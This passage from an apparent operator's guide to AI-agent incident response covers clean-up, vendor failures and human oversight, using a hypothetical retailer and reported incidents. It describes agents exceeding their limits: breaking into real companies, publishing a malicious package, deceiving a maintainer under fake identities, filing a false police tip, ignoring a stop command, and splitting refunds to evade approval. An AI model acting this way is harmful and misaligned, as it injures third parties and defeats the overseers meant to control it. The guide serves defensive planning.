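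| False reports to authorities | A theft report about a customer who stole nothing | Phone the authority, then retract the report in writing |
| Fraudulent documents | An invented safety certificate, uploaded to an online marketplace | Cancel the document, and tell whoever is relying on it |
| Instructions passed to other agents | A note telling the billing agent to skip approvals | Delete the note, and restart any agent that has read it |

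Removing the original output is rarely enough, because harmful code may already be running on someone else's machine, and an agent that has read a bad instruction still has it in its context. Warnings about deceptive messages need to go through a different channel, since a customer who learns that a retailer's emails were false has little reason to trust the next one.

False reports can remain in an official system for a long time. Anthropic's agents submitted 20 visa applications through a public State Department form, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police*. The department did not process them because all were incomplete. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026) dates 19 of them to August 2025, about 14 months before Anthropic told officials.

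### The UK AI Security Institute's July 2026 incident

Agents that AISI was testing produced harmful code, deceptive messages and instructions for other agents within four days. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, describes a comparison of two cyber ranges (simulated networks in which an agent has to solve a hacking challenge) using seven models. The agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs (21%), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs (3%). Most of the actions came from one sustained effort by one agent, so they were not independent.

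In the most serious case, the agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, and used fake identities to press one of them, who refused. When somebody challenged the change in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity. It also tried to send people messages and files directly, some of which contained harmful code. On GitHub, it left public offers to work with other agents on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found these and used them.

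The activity began on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through an anonymity network. Staff began reading the agent's activity within minutes, and within an hour of the alert they had ended every run and isolated the machines. The response was quick, but the activity had already lasted about three days, and AISI had no real-time monitoring of the evaluation.

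AISI found no resulting real-world harm, although some actions had a limited effect. Other people's caution did much to prevent harm. Besides the maintainer, a member of the public was suspicious of the code and opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI concedes that the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases.

The test conditions were deliberately permissive. AISI allowed internet access, switched off the developers' filters against misuse, and did not tell the agents to avoid manipulating people. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge within its limits. But these conditions do not fully explain the behaviour, because in some runs the agent had everything it needed to solve the challenge properly and still went outside it.

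### The false tip to Philadelphia police

A false report to the police took much less effort. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes several cases in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website. In one, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the company's cheaper models, was inventing example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carrying them out. One page was about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia, and the model submitted a false tip through its form.

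At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July 2026, the model submitted a tip in which it claimed to recall "someone matching the description" near a street named on the page, as The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* reports. The page did not describe a suspect, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. The model asked the police to get in touch but left the name and contact fields blank.

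Anthropic discovered Claude's false murder tip on 28 September, 72 days after it was submitted, and told Philadelphia police on 7 October, according to the police statement in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*. The police called the delay unacceptable. The tip site had flagged the tip as spam, so it never reached investigators, and the police have not explained why. They found it in the site's records only after Anthropic contacted them, according to UA.News' *Claude sent Philadelphia police a false murder tip*.

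Anthropic reads the transcript as Claude producing example content, not trying to deceive anyone, though it says further analysis may change its view. Even if that is right, the tip was a malicious output. It presented an invented witness as real, and a detective who believed it could have spent days looking for a person who did not exist. Anthropic describes the real-world impact of all the cases in its report as minimal, which is accurate for the tip only because of a spam filter that Anthropic did not control.

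The instructions for the test ruled out logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but did not mention forms. A rule forbidding an outcome, such as the retailer's "nobody outside the company receives a message" for its research agent, would have covered the tip. UA.News merges this case with a separate test in which Anthropic told the same model to fill in forms but stop before the final step. The model submitted several of those forms because it expected another confirmation page. A ban on submitting forms would have fixed the first test's instructions, but the second test already had such a ban, so it needed a technical block.

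### From stopping the output to repairing the agent

The retailer learns about the laboratory claim on a Monday morning, when the customer who had the shock phones to ask which laboratory it was. The response has six steps:

1. Stop production. Hold the agent's outgoing messages, including any in a queue, and those of every other agent that uses the same model version, instructions or source documents. Refunds can continue if staff write the replies.
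2. Find every copy and recipient. Copies may be in sent mail, chat transcripts, help pages and notes that other agents read.
3. Withdraw or correct. The retailer can delete the claim from its own pages, but it can't take back an email that somebody has read, so it has to send a correction.
4. Warn recipients. A person should write the warning. It should say which statement was false, tell customers to unplug the machine, and give a phone number that they can check against their receipt.
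5. Search for similar outputs, such as invented test results for kettles and toasters.
6. Repair the fault.

The steps overlap. The retailer knows one recipient's name from the start, so it should tell her to unplug the machine during that first phone call, before it has found the others. AISI's clean-up was similar. AISI worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left behind and notify the users they had interacted with, and it contacted other affected parties itself.

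The search for similar outputs usually has to be repeated. Anthropic began its review in July with cybersecurity tests in which the model was not supposed to have internet access, and only later extended it to tests on live websites and to less severe cases. The murder tip came from a test on live web pages, so the first search probably did not cover it. The search also missed records within its original scope. In a September assessment, Anthropic says it used an AI agent to search roughly 141,000 transcripts but missed a set from tests in which the model also had internet access. Staff found that set in August while gathering transcripts for METR, and it contained a fourth break-in, from January. A second search should therefore use a different method, and someone should check that the list of records is complete before the search begins.

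### Recalling 300 messages out of 60,000

Suppose the refund agent has sent 60,000 messages in the past three months. Staff read a random sample of 2,000 and find the laboratory claim, in various wordings, in 10 of them. That is 0.5%, which suggests about 300 bad messages in total. With a sample this size, the true number could easily be anywhere from about 145 to 550, but the estimate is still good enough to decide how many people to put on the job.

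To find the actual messages, the retailer can run a broad search for any mention of tests, laboratories or certificates. If this flags 1,500 messages and each takes two minutes to check, the work takes 50 hours, or a day for six or seven people. Staff should also read some of the messages the search did not flag, because the search can find only the wordings somebody thought to include.

All of this assumes that the retailer kept the text of every message and knows who received it. If it didn't, the job changes:

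| Records kept | Whom the retailer can warn |
|---|---|
| Text and recipient for all 60,000 | The 300 affected customers |
| Text for all, but recipients for only 45,000, because web chats were anonymous | About 225 customers directly. The other 75 can learn of it only from a public notice |
| Recipients for all, but no text | All 60,000 recipients, about 59,700 of whom never received the claim |
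| Neither | Nobody directly |

These figures assume that each message went to a different customer and that the fault was equally common in emails and chats. Missing text is a less obvious problem than missing recipients, because the retailer can still write to everyone. But about 199 of every 200 people will get a safety warning about a message they never saw, and many will ignore it. The retailer can work around both gaps by using sales records. If 4,000 people bought that coffee machine, it can warn all of them, including most of the anonymous chat users.

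Even if the retailer has complete records, some customers may not read the warning. If 60% of the 300 customers open the email, 120 people still believe a laboratory has tested their machine. The retailer should track who has replied or opened the warning and phone the rest. It can't trace copies that customers forwarded to friends, so the warning should ask customers to forward it to those friends too.

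### Why one clean replay proves little

The retailer's engineers add a filter that blocks claims about laboratory tests. They send the agent the original complaint about the electric shock again, and this time the reply is accurate. But a model's answers vary, so the reply might have been accurate without the filter. Suppose the unrepaired agent makes the false claim in one of every five replies to that complaint. It would then pass a single replay 80% of the time, but it would pass 14 in a row only about 4% of the time (0.8 to the power of 14).

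Replaying one complaint tests only that complaint. The fault appeared in 0.5% of all messages, so the engineers also need a large and varied sample. If the fault were still present at that rate, there would be about a 5% chance of finding no faults in 600 messages (0.995 to the power of 600). The engineers would need about 3,000 messages without a fault to show with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1%. At 0.1%, the next 60,000 messages would still contain about 60 bad ones. These calculations assume that the test messages resemble the ones customers will send and that reviewers notice every false claim.

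Filters also tend to work best on the examples engineers had when building them. A filter that looks for the word "laboratory" will miss "our engineers have certified this model", and it may block a truthful reply about a genuine safety test. When Anthropic tried its new detection measures on the cases in its October report, they blocked every one, according to Search Engine Journal. This check is necessary, but it does not show how the measures would handle new cases. Anthropic appears to accept this, since it is keeping all its internal evaluations off the live internet until it confirms that the measures work reliably. It has also moved some tests offline, as Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* reports, and is changing or removing training environments that encourage Claude to get around restrictions. Those changes reduce the number of bad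 outputs a filter has to catch.

The retailer can return its agent to work in stages, so that any remaining fault affects few customers. At first the agent only drafts replies, and staff read each one before it goes out. At about 670 messages a day, they will have the 600 they need within a day, though reading them takes 20 hours of staff time. Next, the agent answers a quarter of customers by itself, and staff read every reply after it is sent. Reaching 3,000 messages takes about 18 days, and if the fault persists at 0.1%, about three customers will receive a false claim. After that, the agent can answer everyone while staff read a random 200 messages a week. They would then see a 0.1% fault only about once every five weeks, so the retailer should also make it easy for customers to report a suspicious reply. If a bad message turns up at any stage, the agent goes back to drafting.

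## Vendor misbehaviour and failures by suppliers

The retailer checked 3,000 messages before it let its repaired agent answer every customer. If the model's supplier replaces the model the following week, the results of that check may not apply to the new one, and the retailer may not know about the change. Suppliers run most of the parts of an agent, so a response plan has to cover what they do.

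### The suppliers behind one agent

The refund agent depends on four suppliers while it works. A model developer trains the model and runs it on its own servers. An agent platform provides the scaffolding, a payment company provides the refund tool, and a cloud host provides machines and storage. A testing firm also attacks the agent before launch to find its weaknesses. Each of the five can see, change or stop something that the retailer can't:

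| Supplier | What it can see | What it can change | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Similar faults at other customers; reasoning that it does not pass on | The model and its built-in filters | The model, for every customer at once |
| Agent platform | Steps that failed before they reached the retailer's log | Hidden instructions and default features | Every running copy of the agent |
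| Tool provider | What a payment request did after it arrived | What the tool does, and the description the model reads | Payments already in the queue |
| Cloud host | Network traffic and backups below the customer's view | Access rules and how long backups last | The machines themselves |
| Testing firm | Full transcripts of its tests | The test's instructions and network settings | A test in progress |

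According to *Key Cybersecurity Contract Provisions For Securing Agentic AI* (2026), a guide by the law firm Mayer Brown, the provider and the customer may each see and control things that the other cannot. For example, PocketOS could not see Railway's offsite backups.

The retailer may also have no contract with some of these companies. If the platform buys the model from the developer, the developer must send any required notice of model changes to the platform. The retailer hears about the changes only if the platform passes the notice on.

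### Five triggers for the plan

The retailer should open a vendor misbehaviour case when any of these things happens:

1. A supplier changes a model or feature without notice. Legal 500's *Managing AI After Approval* (2026) warns that a vendor may substitute a new model, widen its access to customer information or switch on new features after the customer has approved the product.
2. A supplier uses data beyond the contract, for example by training its next model on customers' refund emails.
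3. A supplier's security or configuration fails. The platform might leave the agent's activity log open to anyone on the internet.
4. A supplier refuses or delays evidence, such as the records of what the model received on the day of an incident.
5. A supplier's own agent enters the customer's systems. The platform's support agent might log in to the order system to repair a fault that nobody reported.

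If a supplier refuses to share its records after a fault, the retailer may be unable to tell which customers the fault affected, and it can't warn them until it knows. Such a refusal is easy to leave out of an incident response plan because it can look like a commercial dispute.

### Misconduct and honest faults

Suppose the platform has copied 5,000 refund emails to a company the retailer has never heard of. Somebody at the platform may have sold them, or an engineer may have chosen the wrong setting. The retailer can't tell from the emails which happened, and the platform will copy more of them while the retailer investigates.

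A customer's first steps are the same whether or not the platform is honest. The customer cuts off the data feed, replaces any keys the platform holds, saves its own logs and asks the platform in writing to keep its records. It should save the logs before phoning the platform, which takes a few minutes and protects the evidence if the platform is dishonest.

The retailer's later decisions depend on whether the copying was deliberate. If it was, the retailer can't rely on the platform's own investigation and will probably end the contract. If it was a mistake, the platform's engineers may be the best people to find and fix the fault, although the retailer may still have a claim for its losses.

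### One testing firm and four laboratories

Irregular, a company in Tel Aviv with roughly 45 employees, tests AI models before laboratories release them. In a typical test, it gives a model a fictional company to break into and a hidden piece of data to find. In 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google all reached the live internet during Irregular's tests and broke into real organisations. (The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) also connects Irregular with the attack on Hugging Face, but OpenAI (2026) says that was a separate incident.)

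Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives the most detail. Anthropic had told its Claude models they had no internet access, and believed this was true.

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web domain matched the name of the fictional target. Over four runs it took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. It recognised that the company was real and carried on.
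- Claude Mythos 5 found set-up instructions that named a software package that did not exist. It published a malicious package under that name on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 systems. One was a security company's malware scanner, and Claude used credentials from it to get further into that company.
- An internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

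Anthropic's total of three breached organisations includes the scanner's owner but apparently not the owners of the other 14 systems that ran the package. A count of breaches can therefore understate how many people need a warning. The July account also did not mention that Opus 4.7 had deleted records, which Anthropic added in September.

Griffin and Metz report in *Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing* that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 exploited a security flaw in an outside service, which Meta did not name. During a test, Google's Gemini guessed a password and broke into the systems of a company with the same name as its fictional target. In two other tests, it found credentials in public code repositories and used them to break into the systems of two more companies. Google says the model stopped in all three cases.

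### How long disclosure took

Anthropic began its search on 23 July, two days after OpenAI announced its models' part in the Hugging Face attack. It found the three cases the next day, and on 27 July it notified Irregular and contacted the three organisations. It could reach only two at first, and neither had noticed the break-in. Irregular notified OpenAI on 29 July.

| Laboratory | Date of the break-ins | When the laboratory learned | When the public learned |
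|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first three cases | From April | 24 July, from its own search | 30 July |
| OpenAI | Not given in its statement | 29 July, from Irregular | 4 August |
| Meta | Not given in its statement | Late July, from Irregular | 5 August |
| Anthropic, fourth case | January | August, from its own search | 9 September |
| Google | May | End of July, from Irregular | 18 September |

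Infosecurity Magazine gives the date for Anthropic's fourth case. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) dates all the break-ins to May, which does not fit Anthropic's account.

Google confirmed its case only after the Wall Street Journal reported it. According to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026), Google saw no need for an announcement because its safety checks had worked as intended. This is a weak reason, since the model stopped only after it had entered three companies' systems. But Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm, Google confirms* reports that Google made sure those companies knew, and that a spokesperson said it had notified authorities. The companies needed the warning more than the public did because they had to change passwords.

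Irregular's other clients had to wait for clear information. On or before 7 August, Martin (2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*) asked the firm whether the problem had affected anyone besides Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. A spokesperson declined to give details. Irregular had already told Google by then, but the public did not learn of Google's case for another six weeks.

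### Who accepted responsibility

Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding between itself and Irregular. It said that either company could have reviewed the transcripts or network logs more thoroughly, and that it would approach the repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone". In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published a month later, Anthropic admitted that its earlier security work had overlooked evaluations, especially outside ones. Meta blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular". OpenAI referred to a misconfiguration in the testing environment, while Google emphasised that its model had stopped.

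Irregular accepts that it made a mistake. It says in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that it unintentionally made internet access available and that, through "human oversight", a fictional name matched a real domain. Its chief executive, Dan Lahav, adds that the models made things worse by acting in unexpected ways, according to The Indian Express' *How do you safely test ‘superhuman’ AI models?*.

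Irregular also argues that the laboratories' cases are "not materially separate incidents" because they came from one evaluation scenario. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, disagrees in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, arguing that a shared cause does not make several break-ins a single incident. Anthropic's account supports him, since its first three cases used three different scenarios and only one involved the matching name. An operator could record the open internet connection as one failed safeguard and list the harm to each organisation separately.

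Constantin treats the affair as a failure of supplier management, which is partly right. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler had warned that two disclosures in nine days did not establish an industry pattern. The later cases add little independent evidence of such a pattern, because they came from the same testing firm.

But the open connection does not explain why some models kept going. In July, Anthropic called its cases closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. It withdrew that view in September, after its researchers reran Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript with clearer signs that the internet was real. The model still took offensive actions and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. An operator that finds a supplier's mistake should therefore also keep investigating its own agent.

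### Checking a testing firm's work

Irregular says the incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. Anthropic initially found six affected runs among 141,006. A random sample of 1,000 of those transcripts would have had only about a 4% chance of including any of the six. Irregular says automated monitoring is also difficult, because the models are supposed to carry out attacks and existing tools flag most of what they do. Justin Elze, of the security consultancy TrustedSec, replies that Irregular should have solved this problem before it offered the service.

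Checking the network would have been easier, because an engineer can try to reach an outside website from the test machine before the test starts, without reading any transcripts. Anthropic now asks outside testers who run its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to verify the isolation before every evaluation. It also asks them to confirm that the challenge is solvable, monitor each run live, and end any run that leaves its scope. Their instructions should tell the model not to access the internet, rather than that there is no access, so that it still has a rule to follow if somebody has left a connection open.

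### Contract terms that make a response possible

An operator can demand very little from a supplier during an incident unless the contract already provides for it. The retailer might ask its platform for these terms:

| Term | What the retailer might ask for |
|---|---|
| Definition of an incident | Any harmful or out-of-scope action by the agent, with or without an attacker, and any near-miss |
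| Notice of changes | 30 days' notice of a new model or feature, or same-day notice of an urgent security fix |
| Notification period | A first warning within 24 hours of a suspected incident, and details within 72 |
| Logs | A year's retention, and delivery within two working days in a format the retailer can read |
| Cooperation | A named engineer whom the retailer can phone at any hour, and help until the investigation ends |
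| Suspension | The right to disconnect the agent at once without penalty, and access to the previous model for 90 days |
| Liability | Payment for wrong refunds, customer warnings and staff time, up to an agreed limit |

The numbers are only starting points for negotiation, but the notification period has to leave the retailer enough time to meet its own legal deadlines.

The contract's definition of an incident matters most because the other duties depend on it. If it covers only breaches, the platform owes the retailer no warning about a fault that causes 40 wrong refunds. Mayer Brown suggests that the parties consider including prompt injection, memory poisoning, privilege escalation and behavioural misalignment. It also points out that people may disagree about whether an agent's mistake is a security incident, a product defect or a limitation of the technology. If an agent invents a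 laboratory test, the platform could call this a known limitation of language models and refuse to help. A definition based on what the agent did would avoid that argument.

Legal 500 notes that an investigation may depend on contractual rights to technical records and the vendor's cooperation. Without such rights, even a legislator's request can fail. Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, complained to Anthropic on 2 September that it had not released the logs he had requested. He also asked again whether anyone had collected the test environments' network logs and who was responsible for reviewing them.

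Liability can be hard to settle in advance. If a supplier's order system returns blank delivery dates, the supplier may say that the retailer should have checked for them. The contract can state who must check. The retailer should also read its insurance policies, since Legal 500 warns that they may contain exclusions for AI.

A small retailer probably can't negotiate any of this with a large model developer. It can still compare suppliers' standard terms before it buys, keep its own logs and arrange for staff to take over if it has to disconnect the agent.

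### What suppliers can reasonably refuse

Suppliers have good reasons to withhold some records. A platform's logs may contain other customers' data, and details of an unrepaired weakness could help an attacker. Mayer Brown expects customers and suppliers to negotiate how much the supplier reveals about its systems, given confidentiality, security and operational limits. Anthropic released one lightly redacted transcript and held back the others to protect the organisations that its models had broken into. Early accounts can also contain errors. Anthropic's July account, for example, was wrong about its models' behaviour.

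Irregular sensibly wants the parties to agree on a framework for sharing transcripts before an incident happens. It also defends internet access in some tests, because real attackers use the internet and a test without it may underestimate what a model can do. Its case for waiting to publish is weaker. It wrote in August that it had timed its account to follow public comments from "all relevant customers", but Google had not yet commented publicly.

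Most of these reasons limit what a supplier should hand over, but few justify silence. A first warning can be short, covering what happened, when, and which passwords to change. An independent reviewer can read sensitive records that the customer can't. Anthropic has given METR access to transcripts beyond the period of its four incidents and allowed staff to share confidential information with METR. The first agreement lasts eight weeks, and the two organisations can extend it. Such an arrangement would be excessive for a refund agent, but the retailer and its platform could name a reviewer in their contract.

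The operator also has duties under shared responsibility. If the retailer gave the platform an administrator token that the agent never needed, the platform can fairly object to paying for everything the agent did with it.

### A model change that reduces escalations

The refund agent has instructions to escalate a case to staff if a customer reports a danger or the order record lacks a necessary fact. The model decides when to do this, so a new model can escalate different cases even if the retailer changes nothing. The agent normally escalates about 40 of its 670 messages a day, or 6%. Early one Monday, the platform switches to a new model without telling anyone.

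On Tuesday morning, the retailer's daily report shows 17 escalations for Monday. Chance typically moves the count by about six, and the retailer has set an alert for anything below 22. A smaller drop would be harder to notice. If the rate fell to 5%, the agent would escalate 33 or 34 cases a day, which looks normal, but over a week the count would be about 47 short, roughly three times the usual weekly variation.

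The count may be low because the model changed, because customers reported fewer problems, or because an engineer at the retailer edited the instructions. The retailer therefore keeps 100 old messages that staff agree the agent should escalate, and uses them to test it. Last month the agent escalated 96 of them, and on Tuesday it escalates 71. A gap that large would almost never occur by chance, and using the same messages rules out a change in customers.

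Next, the engineers run the same 100 messages on the previous model, with the same instructions and tools. If the previous model escalates 95, the new model is almost certainly the cause. If it also escalates about 71, they should look for a change in the platform's hidden instructions or filters. If the supplier no longer offers the previous model under a fixed version name, they can show only that the agent's behaviour changed while their own settings did not. The agent's log should record the version name that comes with each reply, but a supplier may change a model without changing its name, so the retailer also needs the test messages.

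The retailer should protect customers before these results arrive. It returns to the previous version if it can. Otherwise, it adds ordinary code that sends every message containing words such as "shock", "smoke" or "burn" to staff, regardless of the model's output, and it requires staff approval for any refund with a missing fact. Staff also read the 653 messages that the agent did not escalate on Monday. At a minute each, this takes about 11 hours, and they can expect to find about 23 that the agent should have escalated. If the retailer had checked the count only once a month, there would have been almost 700 such messages.

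On the same day, the retailer writes to the platform with the times, counts and test results. It asks what changed and when, whether the platform can restore the old model, and whether other customers have reported the same problem. It also asks the platform to preserve its records, and cites the contract's deadline for a reply. Legal 500 advises companies to keep vendors' change notices and their own review decisions. Here, those records would help the retailer show that it received no notice.

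The platform might reply that the new model is better because it sends fewer easy cases to staff. The retailer can test this with another 100 messages that did not need escalation. If the old model escalated 20 of them and the new one escalates 5, the improvement is real, but it does not make up for missing 25 more of the cases that staff needed to see. If the contract allows changes without notice, the retailer may have no claim for breach, but it still has to deal with the incident. If the platform misses the deadline, the retailer records the delay as a further trigger and involves its lawyers. If the retailer accepts the new model, it has to repeat the staged return to service.

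## Failures of human oversight

The refund agent sends about 40 hard cases a day to staff, and a supervisor must approve every refund above $300. Both safeguards depend on the person who receives a bad request to stop it. An oversight failure occurs when that person does not or cannot do so.

### Five links in the oversight chain

Suppose the agent asks a supervisor to approve a $400 refund for an espresso machine that the customer received 50 days ago. For oversight to work, the supervisor must see the right facts, have time to read them, understand them and have the authority to stop the agent, and the agent must stop when told to.

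| Link | How it fails | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Right facts | The approval screen shows the price but not the delivery date | Show a colleague only the screen and ask whether the refund is due |
| Time | The supervisor has 36 seconds for each request | Divide the reviewers' hours by the number of requests |
| Understanding | She reads the date but thinks customers have 60 days | Plant requests with known faults and count how many she refuses |
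| Authority | She can refuse this refund, but only a manager on leave can pause the agent | Ask whoever is on duty on a Saturday to pause it |
| Working stop | She pauses the agent, but 30 refunds already in the queue still go out | Pause it in a drill and time its last action |

One failed link in human oversight can let a bad payment through. If each of the five links worked 90% of the time, independently of the others, all five would work only 59% of the time (0.9 to the power of 5). A supervisor who approves a bad refund because the date was missing leaves the same record as one who was careless, so responders should find out which link failed before they judge the supervisor.

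### What the approval screen leaves out

A request can look harmless when the reason to refuse it appears several steps earlier. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and asks to send it to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name are all acceptable, so a reviewer who sees only this last step will probably approve it.

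They tested four approval screens on 80 unpaid volunteers, 20 for each screen. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, half of them on unsafe requests.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The details, the user's original instruction and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
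| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from adding facts. The further gain from rearranging them could be due to chance, since the 95% interval runs from 19.7 points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 points more. The study was exploratory and the tasks were invented, so the retailer shouldn't expect the same percentages, but it should still put the delivery date and the 30-day rule on the approval screen.

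Facts about an order should come from the order system, not from the agent's summary. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes a participant who used an agent to order food. The agent's log listed three items in the basket, and the participant believed it, but the basket held only two.

### Thirty-six seconds per request

Suppose the retailer responds to the 40 wrong refunds by requiring staff to approve everything its agents do, which produces 1,200 requests a day. Two reviewers working six hours each would have an average of 36 seconds per request. If 900 of the requests arrive in the first half of the day, the reviewers would have only 24 seconds for each of those.

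A careful review means opening the order, reading the complaint and checking the delivery date, which takes about three minutes. The two reviewers can do this for 240 requests a day, a fifth of the total. The other 960 either wait or go through with little or no scrutiny. Reviewing all 1,200 carefully would take ten people a combined 60 hours a day.

The volunteers who saw the two fullest screens approved between a quarter and a third of the unsafe requests, even though they took about 36 seconds per request, which might sound adequate for a simple refund.

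The number of reviewers needed also depends on how easy it is to tell which of an agent's results need checking. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test of two systems whose accuracy when working alone differed by only 0.3 points. To reach the same 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. At 1,200 requests a day, the first system would need about 115 more reviews a day, or nearly six more hours of work. An operator therefore can't plan its staffing from a supplier's accuracy figure alone.

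### Confidence without understanding

Asking reviewers whether they are sure is a poor test of understanding. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 programmers a coding agent that sometimes wrote code with a hidden fault. The faulty code passed the automatic checks, but the instructions warned that these covered only basic functions. The programmers fixed the fault in 28 of 71 tasks. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed it (79%), they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

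Time was a better guide to whether programmers had fixed the fault. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed it and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Visible activity was misleading, since they spent a larger share of the successful tasks not typing, perhaps because they were reading. A retailer that measures its reviewers by clicks per hour could therefore reward the ones who read least.

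Seeing an agent fail helps programmers catch its next fault, but the effect may not last long. Programmers who had just seen an obvious failure caught the next hidden fault in 12 of 24 tasks. When the agent completed one task correctly in between, they caught it in 1 of 11. These samples are small, and the tasks differed in difficulty.

A clearer display can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested a new display on 12 people, who found errors faster but were not meaningfully more accurate overall. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right.

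### Authority to stop, and a stop that works

Reviewers can often refuse a single request but not pause the agent. The retailer could let anyone on duty pause it for up to four hours without asking permission, and let only the head of customer service restart it. A mistaken pause would then delay refunds by a few hours.

The control that pauses an agent has to work outside the model. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) cites the case of a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to. A chat message works only if the model follows it, whereas disabling the agent's key and emptying its queue do not depend on what the model does next. Refusing individual requests can also leave a person unsure whether the agent still respects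 a limit, as happened to a software worker interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), who refused several requests and then saw the agent try another approach.

Many firms may be overestimating their readiness. IT Brew's *How to catch and kill a rogue agent* reports a survey by WanAware in which about 90% of IT leaders said they could find and remove a rogue agent, but only 26% expected to know within minutes what it had affected. These are opinions, and WanAware sells monitoring, so a drill gives better evidence. Commentary on Mondaq, a legal site, recommends a tested ability to pause the agent and revoke its credentials, along with a named owner who answers for its behaviour. If the retailer pauses the agent during a drill and three more refunds go out over the next five minutes, it learns roughly how many refunds would go out after a real stop.

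### Telling a human lapse from a defeated control

An agent can also defeat a control that people are operating properly. A responder can distinguish this from a human failure by asking whether the control would have worked if everyone had done their job.

- Nobody read Saturday's alert until Monday. The alert itself worked, so this is a lapse. If the retailer had scheduled nobody for the weekend, the lapse is the organisation's and not any one employee's.
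- The agent paid $500 as two refunds, each below the approval threshold. The supervisor never received a request, so she did nothing wrong. This is unauthorised behaviour.
- The agent's summary gave a false delivery date, and the supervisor relied on it. She lacked the right facts, and the retailer should investigate both the agent and the screen.

An incident can involve both a lapse by staff and an agent that defeats a control. In June 2026, OpenAI's agents crossed their limits, and the staff who saw the signs let the test continue. The team should record both failures because they need different repairs. A lapse may require a new rota, a better screen or training. If an agent has defeated a control, the operator has to restrict it at once because it may do so again. Until the cause is clear, the operator should assume the agent defeated the control, since wrongly pausing an agent usually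 does less harm than wrongly leaving one running.

### Lapses that are incidents even without harm

If someone switches off the $300 approval step on Friday and restores it on Monday, the retailer should open an incident even though every refund in between might be correct, because nobody will know until staff have checked each one. This lapse would not be an incident under either the OECD's definition or the US agencies', so the operator's own plan has to list such cases.

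| Lapse | Observable test | When to open an incident |
|---|---|---|
| Disabled approval step | Match every refund above $300 with an approval each night, and send a harmless test request each morning | A refund has no approval, or the test request goes straight through |
| Unread high-severity alert | Measure the time from the alert to the first written decision about it | The time passes the plan's deadline, for example 30 minutes |
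| Reviewer who approves everything | Plant bad requests among the real ones | The reviewer approves at least half of the planted requests |

The test for alerts requires a written decision because a person can mark an alert as read without reading it. A maintenance window is not an incident if the owner approved it in writing and set an end time.

An approval rate alone can't identify a careless reviewer, because if one request in 100 is bad, even a perfect reviewer approves 99% of requests. A long run of consecutive approvals is more informative. With the same share of bad requests, a perfect reviewer would have only about a 5% chance (0.99^300) of approving 300 in a row, so a run that long is a good reason to test the reviewer.

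### How often people approve what they should refuse

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the lowest published detection rate, though the company has an interest in the result. In the test, 1,053 paid testers worked with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. An automated check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%).

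Anthropic used these results to justify making the automated check the default for many customers. The testers also had no projects of their own at risk in the test environment, so developers might be more careful at work. In actual use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Many of these approvals are probably correct, since most prompts concern routine commands. But people reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, which suggests that they engage more with a few large decisions than with many small ones.

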